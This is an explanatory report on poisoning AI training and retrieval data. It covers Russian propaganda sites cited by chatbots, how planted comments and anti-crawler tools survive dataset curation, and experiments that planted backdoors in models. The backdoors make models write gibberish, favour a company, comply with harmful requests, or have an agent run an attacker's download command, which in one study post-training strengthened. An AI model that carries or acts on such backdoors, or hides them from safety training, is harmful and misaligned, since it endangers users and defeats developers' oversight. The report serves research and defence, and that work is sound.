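A chatbot can repeat a false claim without having read any of the network's pages. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, only four of the 21 false answers linked to the network for support. Google's Gemini gave 14 of the 21, but nearly all the links to the network came from Microsoft's Copilot, usually in answers that didn't endorse the claim. Gemini may have found the claims elsewhere, learned them in training, or agreed with the question.

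Showing that the sites caused a false answer would require asking the same question with and without them. GDI ran a small comparison of this kind with Claude, excluding 191 sites from its searches in one condition. The sites turned up in searches for 30 of 34 answers when they were allowed, and for only one when they were excluded. Yet a similar number of answers agreed with the false claim, 10 of 34 in one condition and 13 of 34 in the other. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect.

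Sadeghi reports that NewsGuard had noticed something similar in May 2025. Some chatbots had stopped citing the network but still repeated the same claims, now with links to other Russian propaganda sites. When a false story is copied across many sites, chatbots can still repeat it after they stop citing one of them.

### Other audits since October 2025

Chatbots also cite Russian sources whose state ties are open or barely concealed. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation. The institute asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek questions in five languages about the war in Ukraine. Of the 300 answers, 18 per cent cited sources attributed to the Russian state, including the broadcaster RT and sites tied to Russian intelligence. The rate was 11 per cent for neutral questions, 18 per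 cent for biased ones and 24 per cent for demands for evidence supporting a pro-Russian view.

Only two links in the study led to the Pravda network. This weakens the case that the network has unusual influence on chatbots, although the institute asked about broad topics rather than the network's own stories. The study also counted citations rather than false claims, and a link to a Russian ministry can be appropriate in an answer about peace talks.

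The same caution applies to *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a report by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. The report found that most chatbot answers about international conflicts cited propaganda aligned with the interests of America's adversaries.

Language made little difference in the institute's study, but it tested only English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. Sadeghi points to tests in which chatbots were especially likely to cite the network in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian, where fewer reliable pages compete with it.

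In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published a test of five models, using 50 stories from the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation is a fake human rights organisation set up by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group. Nilsson-Julien reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that 16.6 per cent of the answers could serve propaganda, because they endorsed the foundation's material or presented it as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9 per cent discussed the topic without revealing that the source was under sanctions, and 52 per cent rejected or debunked the claims in some way.

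Some of the models tested were very different from the products most people use. OpenAI replied that the model tested had since been retired and had never been the public version of ChatGPT, and Mistral also distinguished its raw model from its finished assistant. The flyingpenguin blog post *Haversack of RAG* accepts that chatbots go along with leading questions about made-up stories roughly one time in six, but argues that Demos had not shown that Russia rigged the websites to influence AI. The foundation dates from 2021, so it can't have begun as a project to influence ChatGPT, though its methods may have changed since. In *AI Manipulation*, Miller, a co-author of the Demos report, stresses that the test concerned pages that models retrieve from the live web, not their training data.

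More recent results depend heavily on the product and the question. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 30 questions that the American broadcaster NPR wrote with NewsGuard, about false stories from Russia, China and Iran that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. The chatbots did "surprisingly well", but some of the AI summaries above search results warranted more caution. GDI reported much worse figures two months later, using questions chosen because reliable coverage was missing.

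Models also differ widely in how well they resist propaganda. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports on an Estonian test from June 2026 that put 75 questions in three languages to 60 models. Anthropic's Claude models did best, and Mistral's were in the bottom third. A Claude model also graded the answers, although disinformation experts had checked its grading.

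### Propaganda in training data

All the audits so far tested finished systems, most of which could search the web, so they reveal little about what the models learned in training. In April 2026, DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* looked for the propaganda in Common Crawl and then in a trained model. The archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

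That is a thousandfold increase, but from almost nothing. Even if all 40,000 were in a single release of about two billion pages, they would make up one page in 50,000. DFRLab expects this material "almost certainly" to skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. The archive figures alone can't confirm this forecast, because developers filter what they take from Common Crawl. DFRLab also cites an experiment in which 250 documents were enough to compromise a model, but that experiment planted a backdoor rather than changing a model's answers about a war.

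DFRLab tested whether a model had learned particular texts by giving it the opening sentence of an article and letting it continue. If the continuation matches the original almost word for word, the model very probably saw the text in training. DFRLab used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta that has not gone through post-training. A chatbot is less suitable because post-training can stop it from simply continuing a text.

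The model completed, almost word for word, a January 2023 RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. DFRLab thinks this is probably because Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times during 2023. The model also reproduced most of a press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. It reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, part of Russia's Doppelgänger campaign, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.

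DFRLab concludes that pages in the archive don't necessarily end up in the training data. This is true, but the failed test is weak evidence for it, because models memorise only a small part of their training data. Meta may have filtered out the Doppelgänger pages, or the model may have been trained on them without memorising any. The RT result doesn't show that the model treats the story as true, since a model can reproduce an article from its first sentence and still call its claims false when asked about them. RT is also an openly Russian broadcaster with millions of human visitors a month, so its article is not evidence that propaganda written for machines has worked.

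DFRLab could not run the same test on the Pravda network. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles and almost a year before Common Crawl held more than a few dozen of the English ones, so a failure to complete a Pravda article would have been uninformative. A proper test needs a large base model with more recent training data, and DFRLab notes that few developers release such models. When developers publish their training data, as the Allen Institute for AI does for Olmo 3, researchers can search it for the network's pages instead.

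## Can planted text get into training data?

Some planted text has already entered training data, though the confirmed amount is tiny. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searched two parts of FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset built from Common Crawl, for the output of tools that people run against AI crawlers. It found one page of computer-generated nonsense among more than 443 million documents. Curation discards most of what a crawler collects, planted or not, but it filters by traits such as language, layout and repetition and doesn't check whether the text is true.

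### When a listed page changes hands

Early evidence about this route came mostly from images. Most of the datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied in 2023 were lists of web addresses, each paired with a caption or a person's name. They didn't include the pictures themselves, because storing billions of pictures is expensive and can raise privacy and copyright problems. One of the largest, LAION-5B, lists five billion pictures. Anyone who trains a model on such a dataset has to download the pictures from their original websites, sometimes years after its makers compiled the list.

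A website's owner only rents its domain name. Suppose a dataset lists the address of a photograph on a bakery's website with the caption "rye loaf". If the baker closes the shop and stops paying for the domain, someone else can register it and put a different picture at the same address. The next developer to download the dataset will get the new picture with the old caption.

Carlini and colleagues found lapsed domains in every dataset they checked. The share of pictures on such domains ranged from 0.09 per cent in one of the newest datasets to 6.5 per cent in the oldest. A dataset released during their study already contained lapsed domains on the day it came out, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it.

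The researchers registered some of the lapsed domains and recorded the visits to find out whether people still downloaded these lists. They served no pictures, so they did not alter anyone's data. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that a malicious owner of the domains could have tampered with.

They also looked for signs that someone had already done this. In one dataset, for which they still had the original pictures, only one domain had both a new owner and new pictures. The owner was a speculator who served an advertisement in place of every image. In another, LAION-400M, they found nothing malicious, but they examined only a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains whose pictures had changed by August 2022.

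### Edits that a snapshot preserves

Wikipedia presents a related problem for text. Anyone can edit it, and volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes. But Wikipedia forbids crawlers to copy the live site, so developers use the complete snapshots that the Wikimedia Foundation publishes regularly. If the snapshot program copies an article after someone inserts a falsehood and before a volunteer removes it, the falsehood stays in that snapshot permanently. A model trained on the snapshot can learn from the falsehood even if no visitor to the live page ever saw it.

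Carlini and colleagues estimated from 18 months of public editing records, without making any edits themselves, that 6.5 per cent of malicious edits to English Wikipedia could have entered a snapshot. The estimate assumes a well-prepared attacker and ignores Wikipedia's blocks and editing limits, so nobody could have altered close to 6.5 per cent of the encyclopedia. The rate was higher in 22 of the 35 other languages they examined, and datasets in those languages tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia than English ones do.

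### Which fixes were adopted

For datasets distributed as lists of addresses, Carlini and colleagues proposed a check based on cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. The dataset's makers publish a hash for each picture, and the download program discards any picture that no longer matches. Six datasets, including LAION-400M, added hashes after the researchers contacted their makers. The researchers also added an optional check to the program that made about three-quarters of the requests they had recorded.

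Websites often change their pictures for innocent reasons, such as to make them smaller, and the check rejects those pictures too. Of the 3.3 million pictures in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who applied the check strictly would therefore lose more than half of the pictures still available. LAION-400M's makers left the check optional, and three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes at all.

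At least one much larger dataset does include hashes. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) describes CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion pictures with a hash for each. The hashes protect a developer only if the download program checks the downloaded pictures against them. Two older collections of celebrity faces already had hashes when Carlini and colleagues began their study, but of the six most popular download programs for each, only one checked them.

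Carlini and colleagues suggested two remedies for Wikipedia. The Wikimedia Foundation could copy articles in random order, or it could delay releasing each snapshot and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. On English Wikipedia, waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from about 50 to 90 per cent. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the problem before publication, but the paper does not report that the foundation adopted either remedy.

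The paper's peer reviewers objected that these attacks work only where standard protection is missing. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the past decade had lacked it. The reply is fair, but it also means the study mainly exposed a neglected precaution.

Neither precaution works for Common Crawl, because its pages have no trusted original to compare with and no community of editors to correct them. Carlini and colleagues left this problem to future research. Common Crawl is also the more important source for language models, and *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts it at more than 300 billion pages. Planted text certainly reaches the unfiltered archive, since Khodayari and colleagues found their instructions there and DFRLab found Russian propaganda.

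### Comments on other people's websites

A person who wants text in Common Crawl doesn't need to own a website, because many sites publish what their visitors write. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment planted on a web page would survive into a finished dataset. It assumes an attacker who can post publicly but has no access to the developer's systems and doesn't know which pages a crawler will visit.

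The researchers began with 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl and counted those with comments. To avoid harming real websites, they simulated the planting by replacing comments on archived pages with test passages. They then ran the pages through the published tools used to build Dolma 3, the dataset used to train Olmo 3. They also posted comments on private copies of blogging software to confirm that a crawler would receive them.

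| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The comment survives when a program extracts the page's text | 71.9% |
| The page passes basic rules, for example on length and repetition | 28.8% |
| The page passes the filter for English | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

Each percentage applies to what remains after the previous step. The last three multiply to 5.5 per cent, the share of extracted comments that survive filtering. An attempt to comment on a page picked at random from the crawl would therefore have a 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 chance of reaching the dataset, which is about 0.13 per cent, or roughly one in 750. Removing duplicate documents made no difference.

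The filters did little to single out the test passages. With the original comments in place, 7.2 per cent of the pages passed, and Graf and colleagues did not consider the difference from 5.5 per cent significant. These filters score each page as a whole, including visitors' comments. If a stranger mentions the baker's invented prize below a newspaper article about bread, the filters score the article and the comment together.

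Graf and colleagues compare their 0.13 per cent with Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067 per cent of its documents, and conclude that comments could affect more of the dataset than all of Wikipedia does. But their figure is a share of the pages before filtering, while Wikipedia's is a share of the documents left afterwards. The same surviving pages would make up a larger share of the smaller, filtered dataset, which would strengthen the comparison.

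Its other assumptions have the opposite effect. The comment total assumes that somebody posts on every page in the archive that has comments, which no one could do. Wikipedia's documents are also whole articles, whereas the test comments averaged fewer than 40 words, so counting documents exaggerates the amount of planted text. The comparison still shows that Wikipedia is a small part of modern training data and that protecting it would leave most of the web unprotected.

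The starting figure of 3.4 per cent is probably too high as well, because it includes pages that display comments but don't accept new ones from strangers. In a separate count, Graf and colleagues found that only 23 per cent of pages with comment software had a form that people could use without an account. If that share applied to the main sample, the final estimate for someone without accounts would fall from 0.13 to about 0.03 per cent. Moderators and spam filters would also remove some comments, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not see these defences in archived pages.

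Their result is therefore a rough estimate of the chance that planted comments get into training data under one public set of filters. They didn't look for real planted comments in a dataset. They suggest that, during curation, developers could remove comments before extracting the text or filter them separately.

### Why advertisements don't get through

Advertisers also place text on websites they don't own, and they can reach far more pages than someone posting comments. But when Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages, they found no text advertisements, and almost 93 per cent of the slots were empty.

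With automated advertising, the server sends a page with a blank space and a short program in place of each advertisement. When a visitor's browser runs the program, advertisers bid for the space and the winner's advertisement appears. Common Crawl saves the page as the server sent it and doesn't run the program, so the archived copy doesn't include the advertisement.

Some crawlers do run such programs, so the researchers reloaded 10,000 of the pages in a full browser, and most of the slots filled. About three-quarters of them held a sealed frame, a page within the page whose contents the surrounding site cannot read. Another 5.6 per cent contained readable text, but the researchers found none written by an advertiser. Two-thirds of the text was topic suggestions that Google shows when it has no advertisement to display, and the rest was stray computer code.

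Browser makers and advertising networks introduced the sealed frames for other reasons, so the protection is accidental. It also covers only automated advertisements. Graf and colleagues excluded sponsored articles and other promotions that a site's owner places directly, which can be ordinary text on the page.

### Traps and poison for AI crawlers

Some website owners want AI developers to collect bad text. Many have asked crawlers to stay away and believe the crawlers ignore them, and others object to AI training altogether. Zhang and colleagues looked for resistance to AI in 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities. They found 3,312 posts about concrete actions against AI, but only 151 of them were about data poisoning. Tools that alter pictures to protect artists' work were far more popular, though some of these tools are also meant to damage models that train on the altered pictures.

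The researchers then studied three tools that produce text or computer code.

| Tool | What a crawler receives | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Nepenthes | An endless maze of linked pages, delivered slowly and filled with nonsense | Waste the crawler's time |
| Iocaine | Generated pages of titles, loose words and links, with no article | Waste the crawler's resources |
| Poison Fountain | Fluent text and working-looking code that contain deliberate errors | Damage models trained on it |

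The first two are known as tarpits. Nepenthes builds its sentences one word at a time, choosing words that often follow one another in a sample of real writing. A few words in a row may sound natural, but the page makes no sense. Zhang and colleagues tested Iocaine by running their own crawler on a private copy. On an ordinary site of similar design, the crawler ran out of pages after 395 requests. In Iocaine's maze, it still had 5,053 addresses left to visit when the researchers stopped it at 1,500 requests.

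Poison Fountain is the only one of the three whose main aim is to change what a model learns. Its developer runs a central service that generates new text for each request, and owners of other websites can set up their servers to pass that text to AI crawlers. Three reviewers checked 322 samples for certain kinds of error and found at least one in 68 per cent of them. One news item, for example, named a baseball team that doesn't exist.

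The movement around the tool is small. Its developer wrote more than half of the posts in the tool's Reddit community. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this kind of data poisoning depends on a few people who maintain a shared service.

Even a company that publishes its data for others to use may add false entries to it. Volunteers who archive the public downloads of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, report that the company began including watermarks or poisoned data in June 2025. They saw no sign of this in the December 2025 release, and they keep a public list that helps users remove the false entries from earlier releases.

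### What the crawlers kept

Zhang and colleagues searched Reddit posts and comments for public addresses where such tools were running and found eight. They then downloaded every page that Common Crawl had archived from those addresses between January and June 2026. The pages included 564 distinct documents of generated text, which came from three of the eight addresses. Nepenthes produced 495 of these, Poison Fountain 14, and a blogger's own tarpit 55.

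The other five addresses had contributed nothing, for ordinary reasons. For example, one blocked AI crawlers, and another had returned only "too many requests" errors. All three successful addresses belonged to the tools' developers, so the 564 documents are not evidence that the tools work on the websites of other people who install them.

The count is low partly because it includes only addresses disclosed on Reddit. Two more sites, run by Iocaine's developer, had supplied another 4,353 distinct documents, almost eight times as many as the other three together. Poison Fountain's total may also be far too low, because websites pass on its output under their own addresses, and a search for known passages won't find text that is always new. The researchers checked one independent installation, and Common Crawl had no record of it. Even several thousand documents would be very few in an archive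 that adds billions of pages a month.

Text that reaches the archive must still get into a finished dataset. FineWeb, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues searched, contains no crawls after June 2025, so of the three disclosed sources only Nepenthes could have reached it. Common Crawl captured 53 pages of the Nepenthes maze in four of the crawls FineWeb used. The researchers searched the two parts of FineWeb that correspond to 36 of those pages and found one of them. Its capture time matched Common Crawl's record to the second, which leaves little doubt about where it came from. The page was nonsense, but FineWeb's language filter gave it a score of 0.985 out of 1 for being English.

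The researchers rebuilt FineWeb's filters and ran them on archived pages from the maze. Three per cent passed, so one page in 36 is about what they expected.

### What curation removes

The researchers ran the same kind of test on fresh output from all three tools, using the published methods behind three datasets made from Common Crawl: FineWeb, C4 and DCLM. All three methods follow the usual curation steps, and DCLM's adds a classifier, a program trained on examples of good and bad pages. For comparison, the researchers put ordinary pages through the same steps.

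| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, based on books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Nepenthes, based on web pages | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary pages from Common Crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| The same, English pages only | 33.2% | 46.8% | – |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
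| Text already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

Poison Fountain's text survived FineWeb's filtering less often than ordinary English pages did, and C4's about equally often. It survived both more often than ordinary pages in all languages, mostly because only about 28 per cent of those pages were in English and both methods discard the rest.

The lower rate under FineWeb came from the form of the text, not from the filters detecting errors. A single rule about form caused nearly all the removals of Poison Fountain's output. Most of that output is written in the style of technical documentation, and FineWeb removed genuine documentation even more thoroughly. FineWeb kept 27 of the samples that the reviewers had read, and 23 of those contained errors. That is a higher proportion than before filtering, but the sample is too small to show that filtering made the text worse.

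DCLM's figures are low because it discards almost everything. It kept only 1.2 per cent of text that had already passed FineWeb's filters, and slightly more of the nonsense from Nepenthes. When the researchers ran DCLM's classifier without the earlier steps, it accepted 42.6 per cent of Poison Fountain's text but only 11.2 per cent of ordinary English pages. The earlier steps had been removing the poisoned text before it reached the classifier.

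The filters stopped most of the output from Nepenthes and Iocaine, but 69 per cent of the archived pages from the blogger's tarpit passed FineWeb's filters and 64 per cent passed C4's. The FineWeb figure comes from few pages, so the true rate could be anywhere from 56 to 80 per cent. Survival varies too much between tools for a single rate to describe all tarpits.

Computer code provides the clearest comparison. Zhang and colleagues tested Poison Fountain's code with the filters behind StarCoder2, an open model for programming. The filters kept 93.6 per cent of it, compared with 95.0 per cent of ordinary code from GitHub. Among the samples that reviewers checked, the share containing errors barely fell, from 66.5 per cent before filtering to 65.2 per cent afterwards. However, StarCoder2 learned from public code collections, not web pages, so the test shows what would happen if someone uploaded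 the code to such a collection.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that curation filters documents by their form, not by whether their content is correct. They found the same pattern in three sets of poisoned examples from earlier research. The poisoned versions survived curation at rates within 6.4 percentage points of the clean originals, and sometimes at higher rates.

This conclusion is well supported for the public methods. They were designed to remove menus, spam and gibberish from billions of pages at low cost, so false text can pass through them if it is well written.

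Checking for truth would be much harder. Zhang and colleagues asked six language models to look for errors in the Poison Fountain samples, using the same written guidelines as the human reviewers. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, the human reviewers' agreement with one another was 0.92, while the models' agreement with them ranged from 0.16 to 0.57. The models were better at spotting a false fact or an invented name than faulty logic that ran through a whole document. These were not the strongest models of 2026, and a better one might do well, but a developer would have to run it on billions of pages.

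### What the leading developers don't publish

All of these survival rates come from methods that anyone can inspect, but the companies behind the most widely used models do not publish their filters in comparable detail. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on how much they disclose, found that they were most secretive about the data and computing power used for training. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from changes to the test, since Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) says its researchers raised the standard for several questions and scored some companies for the first time.

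Private filters could be stricter than the public ones. A large company can have language models score its documents, as the developers of *JoyAI-LLM Flash* did, and it can block addresses known to serve generated text. But private crawlers may also collect pages that Common Crawl misses, including some that appear only in a full browser. Zhang and colleagues studied Common Crawl because companies don't publish what their commercial crawlers fetch or store. The figures of 0.13 per cent for comments and 13 per cent for Poison Fountain's text under FineWeb could be too high or too low for the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, and outsiders have no data to correct them.

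## What does poisoned training data do to the finished model?

In experiments, poisoned training data has made models write gibberish, favour one company over another and issue harmful commands. Some of these faults survived post-training, while others faded or disappeared. All the firm evidence comes from models that researchers poisoned themselves. The largest had 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than the leading commercial models.

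The researchers added the poison directly to the training data, so their results show what planted text can do once it gets through crawling and curation, which most of it never does.

### The first test of survival

Early experiments on language models mostly poisoned post-training data, which someone who can only publish web pages is unlikely to reach. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to poison pretraining data and then check which effects remained in the finished chatbot.

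The team trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Poison made up 0.1 per cent of those tokens. Post-training used only clean data, first example answers and then pairs of better and worse answers. They tested four behaviours, each in its own set of models.

| Behaviour | Needs a trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of responses |
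| Repeating the text it was given, which may be confidential | Yes | Except at the smallest size, models leaked more than clean models did under a handcrafted attack |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase |
| Preferring one product, or one wrong answer to a factual comparison | No | A consistent shift towards the planted answer |

The researchers counted a behaviour as surviving if it left any measurable difference from an unpoisoned model. Three of the four met this generous standard. The gibberish backdoor was the strongest, and it still clearly survived when the team cut the poison to 0.001 per cent, or one token in 100,000. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote no more gibberish than clean ones.

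Safety training seemed to remove the backdoor for harmful requests, but the trigger still disrupted the models' answers, which often became incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn the intended behaviour, since they received only about 5 per cent of a full training run. A stronger model might have learned and kept it. Hubinger and colleagues reported earlier in 2024 that safety training could fail to remove a backdoor, but they had planted theirs after pretraining, using a large amount of malicious data.

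### Why 250 documents came as a surprise

The amount of text in 0.1 per cent of a dataset grows with the dataset. Developers usually train larger models on more data, roughly in proportion to their size. If poison had to make up a fixed percentage of the data, poisoning a model 20 times larger would take about 20 times as much poisoned text, and the largest models would be the hardest to poison. Earlier research had assumed something like this, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

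Souly, Rando and colleagues tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by training 72 models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger. In the main comparison, every model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

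The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. With 250, it worked almost equally well in the smallest and largest models, even though the documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's, a more than 20-fold difference.

Larger models learn more from each example, which may roughly cancel out the effect of the extra clean text. The trigger is presumably absent from that text, so little in it would teach the model to respond differently to the trigger. Clean text can still weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues taught a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, but it slowly declined when they continued training on clean text alone.

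They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a later and much smaller round of training. The backdoor made Meta's Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how well it worked. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can even strengthen its effect. But this depends on what the clean data contains. In the same experiments, mixing in general instructions weakened the planted behaviour.

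The percentage of poisoned data is still a useful measure when the damage is a general loss of quality. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a share of the pretraining data and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. The proportional rise in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed Δ ≈ Cε^a, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. They prove that under standard smoothness assumptions a would normally equal 2, so halving the poisoned share would cut the damage to a quarter. Their measured exponents were not whole numbers, which they attribute to rare but informative examples in the data. They used larger shares of poison than the backdoor studies because they wanted to damage the whole model rather than plant one hidden response.

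### What the 250 documents did not show

The 250 documents in the study by Souly and colleagues only taught models to write gibberish, but people often treat the result as if 250 documents could make any model do anything. DFRLab cited the result in its forecast about propaganda.

Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) says the result makes poisoning more plausible but does not show that 250 documents could teach a leading model to leak data.

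The study claims that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor stays nearly constant as models grow, and that this number is about 250. These claims are separate, because a more complicated behaviour could need far more documents and still need the same number at every model size. Souly and colleagues leave open whether harder behaviours need more documents. They also did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training, so the experiment shows how easily a model can acquire a backdoor, but not whether users of the finished product would encounter it.

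### False medical claims

A model that has learned a false claim could repeat it without any trigger to anyone who asks about the subject, but the rest of its training data may contradict the claim.

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber and colleagues added AI-written medical misinformation to the Pile, a public training dataset. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes their vaccine result, in which replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001 per cent) with 2,000 false articles increased harmful content in the model's output by 4.8 per cent. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, that increase occurred in response to adversarial prompts, so it does not show how often an ordinary patient would receive harmful advice.

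The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard language benchmarks. NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works, reports that common tests for medical models also failed to identify them.

The increase was modest, but the false text made up a very small share of the data, and reliable sources cover the subject extensively. Ordinary false prose can therefore have a measurable effect, even without a trigger. This result does not establish what would happen with an invented subject such as the Silver Sieve, where no clean text would contradict the false claim.

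### Slanted preferences that fade

Graf and colleagues, whose work on comments in training data appeared earlier, also tested what such text does to a model. They wrote passages favouring one company over its rival in each of three pairs: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. The baker would want something similar if she hoped future chatbots would prefer her shop to the one across the square.

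They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens per parameter. Then they compared the probabilities each model assigned to two answers that differed only in the companies' names. A score of 50 per cent would mean no overall preference, and the clean models scored between 51 and 57 per cent.

The table shows how many percentage points higher the score was than a clean model's when 0.1 per cent of the tokens were poison. Post-training here consisted only of example answers about safety and general conversation.

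| Parameters | Shift after pretraining | Shift after post-training | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Pretraining produced nearly the same slant in models of every size. Post-training removed more than half of it in the smallest model and at least 86 per cent in the two largest. With only 0.001 per cent poison, pretraining produced a weaker slant, but post-training removed a smaller share of it. At least 60 per cent remained in the three smallest models, and 14 and 21 per cent remained in the two largest. The figure of "under 15 per cent" for the larger models therefore applies only to the highest amount of poison.

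After post-training, the amount of poison had no clear effect on the largest model's remaining shift, which was 2.3 points with 0.001 per cent poison, 3.3 with 0.01 per cent and 2.6 with 0.1 per cent. The test used only 20 held-out question pairs for each pair of companies, so chance may account for much of the variation between such small shifts. In one of the two other formats the researchers tried for the planted text, the largest model showed no remaining slant.

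These scores also don't measure how often a chatbot would recommend Citroën in its own words. A small shift in probability can change the chatbot's answer if two answers are almost equally likely, but it may never have a visible effect if one is much more likely or the chatbot declines to choose.

The fading is encouraging, but it conflicts with the earlier finding of Zhang and colleagues, who used the same share of poison and a similar test. They found that slanted preferences survived in models of up to 7 billion parameters, even after a second step of post-training. They tested 100 comparisons rather than three and used different post-training data, either of which might explain the disagreement. The safest conclusion is that post-training can remove most of a slant, but developers can't rely on it.

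### A backdoor that runs a command

A fault in an AI agent can do more direct harm than a slanted answer. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether poisoned pretraining data could make an agent issue a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program.

The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, with 0.1 per cent poison. They then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents that write commands for a computer, first with example answers, then with preference pairs, and finally with reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program could check. They repeated the whole process three times for each poisoned model in the main experiment, because results can vary with the random choices in training.

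The researchers compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that doesn't occur in ordinary text, so an attacker would have to place it somewhere the agent will read it. The other was ordinary text that might already appear in the target's own work, so the attacker wouldn't need to add anything later.

In the largest model, the headline success rates are 92.7 per cent for the ordinary trigger and 10.5 per cent for the rare one. Each model received about 1,000 prompts and generated 32 responses to each. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of the 32 contained the command, so the rates don't measure how often the agent issued it.

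| Parameters | Ordinary trigger: at least 1 of 32 | Ordinary trigger: single attempt | Rare trigger: at least 1 of 32 | Rare trigger: single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Counting success over 32 attempts is reasonable for an agent that repeatedly encounters the same trigger, since one success may be enough for the attacker. The single-attempt rate better describes the risk in one request. That rate is still alarming for the ordinary trigger, at about one in two, and is about one in 55 for the rare trigger.

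The successes with the rare trigger were also concentrated in a few prompts. Only 10.5 per cent of prompts produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, compared with the roughly 44 per cent expected if every prompt had carried the same 1.8 per cent risk on each attempt. In the prompts that did produce it, the command appeared in roughly one response in six. Something about those tasks evidently made the backdoor more likely to work, so repeating a prompt that has failed may succeed less often than the 1.8 per cent average.

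### What post-training did to the backdoor

Post-training made the backdoor more visible instead of removing it. With the ordinary trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model's average rate of at least one success in 32 attempts was 30.2 per cent after pretraining. The rate rose to 92.0 per cent after training on example answers, then was 91.3 per cent after preference training and 92.7 per cent after reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues explain that a pretrained model does not yet know the format in which an agent receives requests and writes commands. Clean training taught the model that format, which also gave it a way to act on the poisoned association.

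Reinforcement learning weakened the rare trigger, from 13.8 to 10.5 per cent in the largest model, but the poison's design mattered much more. The researchers tested two designs for the poisoned documents, and the figures above come from the stronger one. With the weaker design, the ordinary trigger succeeded at least once in 32 attempts only 3.2 per cent of the time in the largest model, and the rare trigger never did. The amount of poison alone is therefore a poor predictor of its strength.

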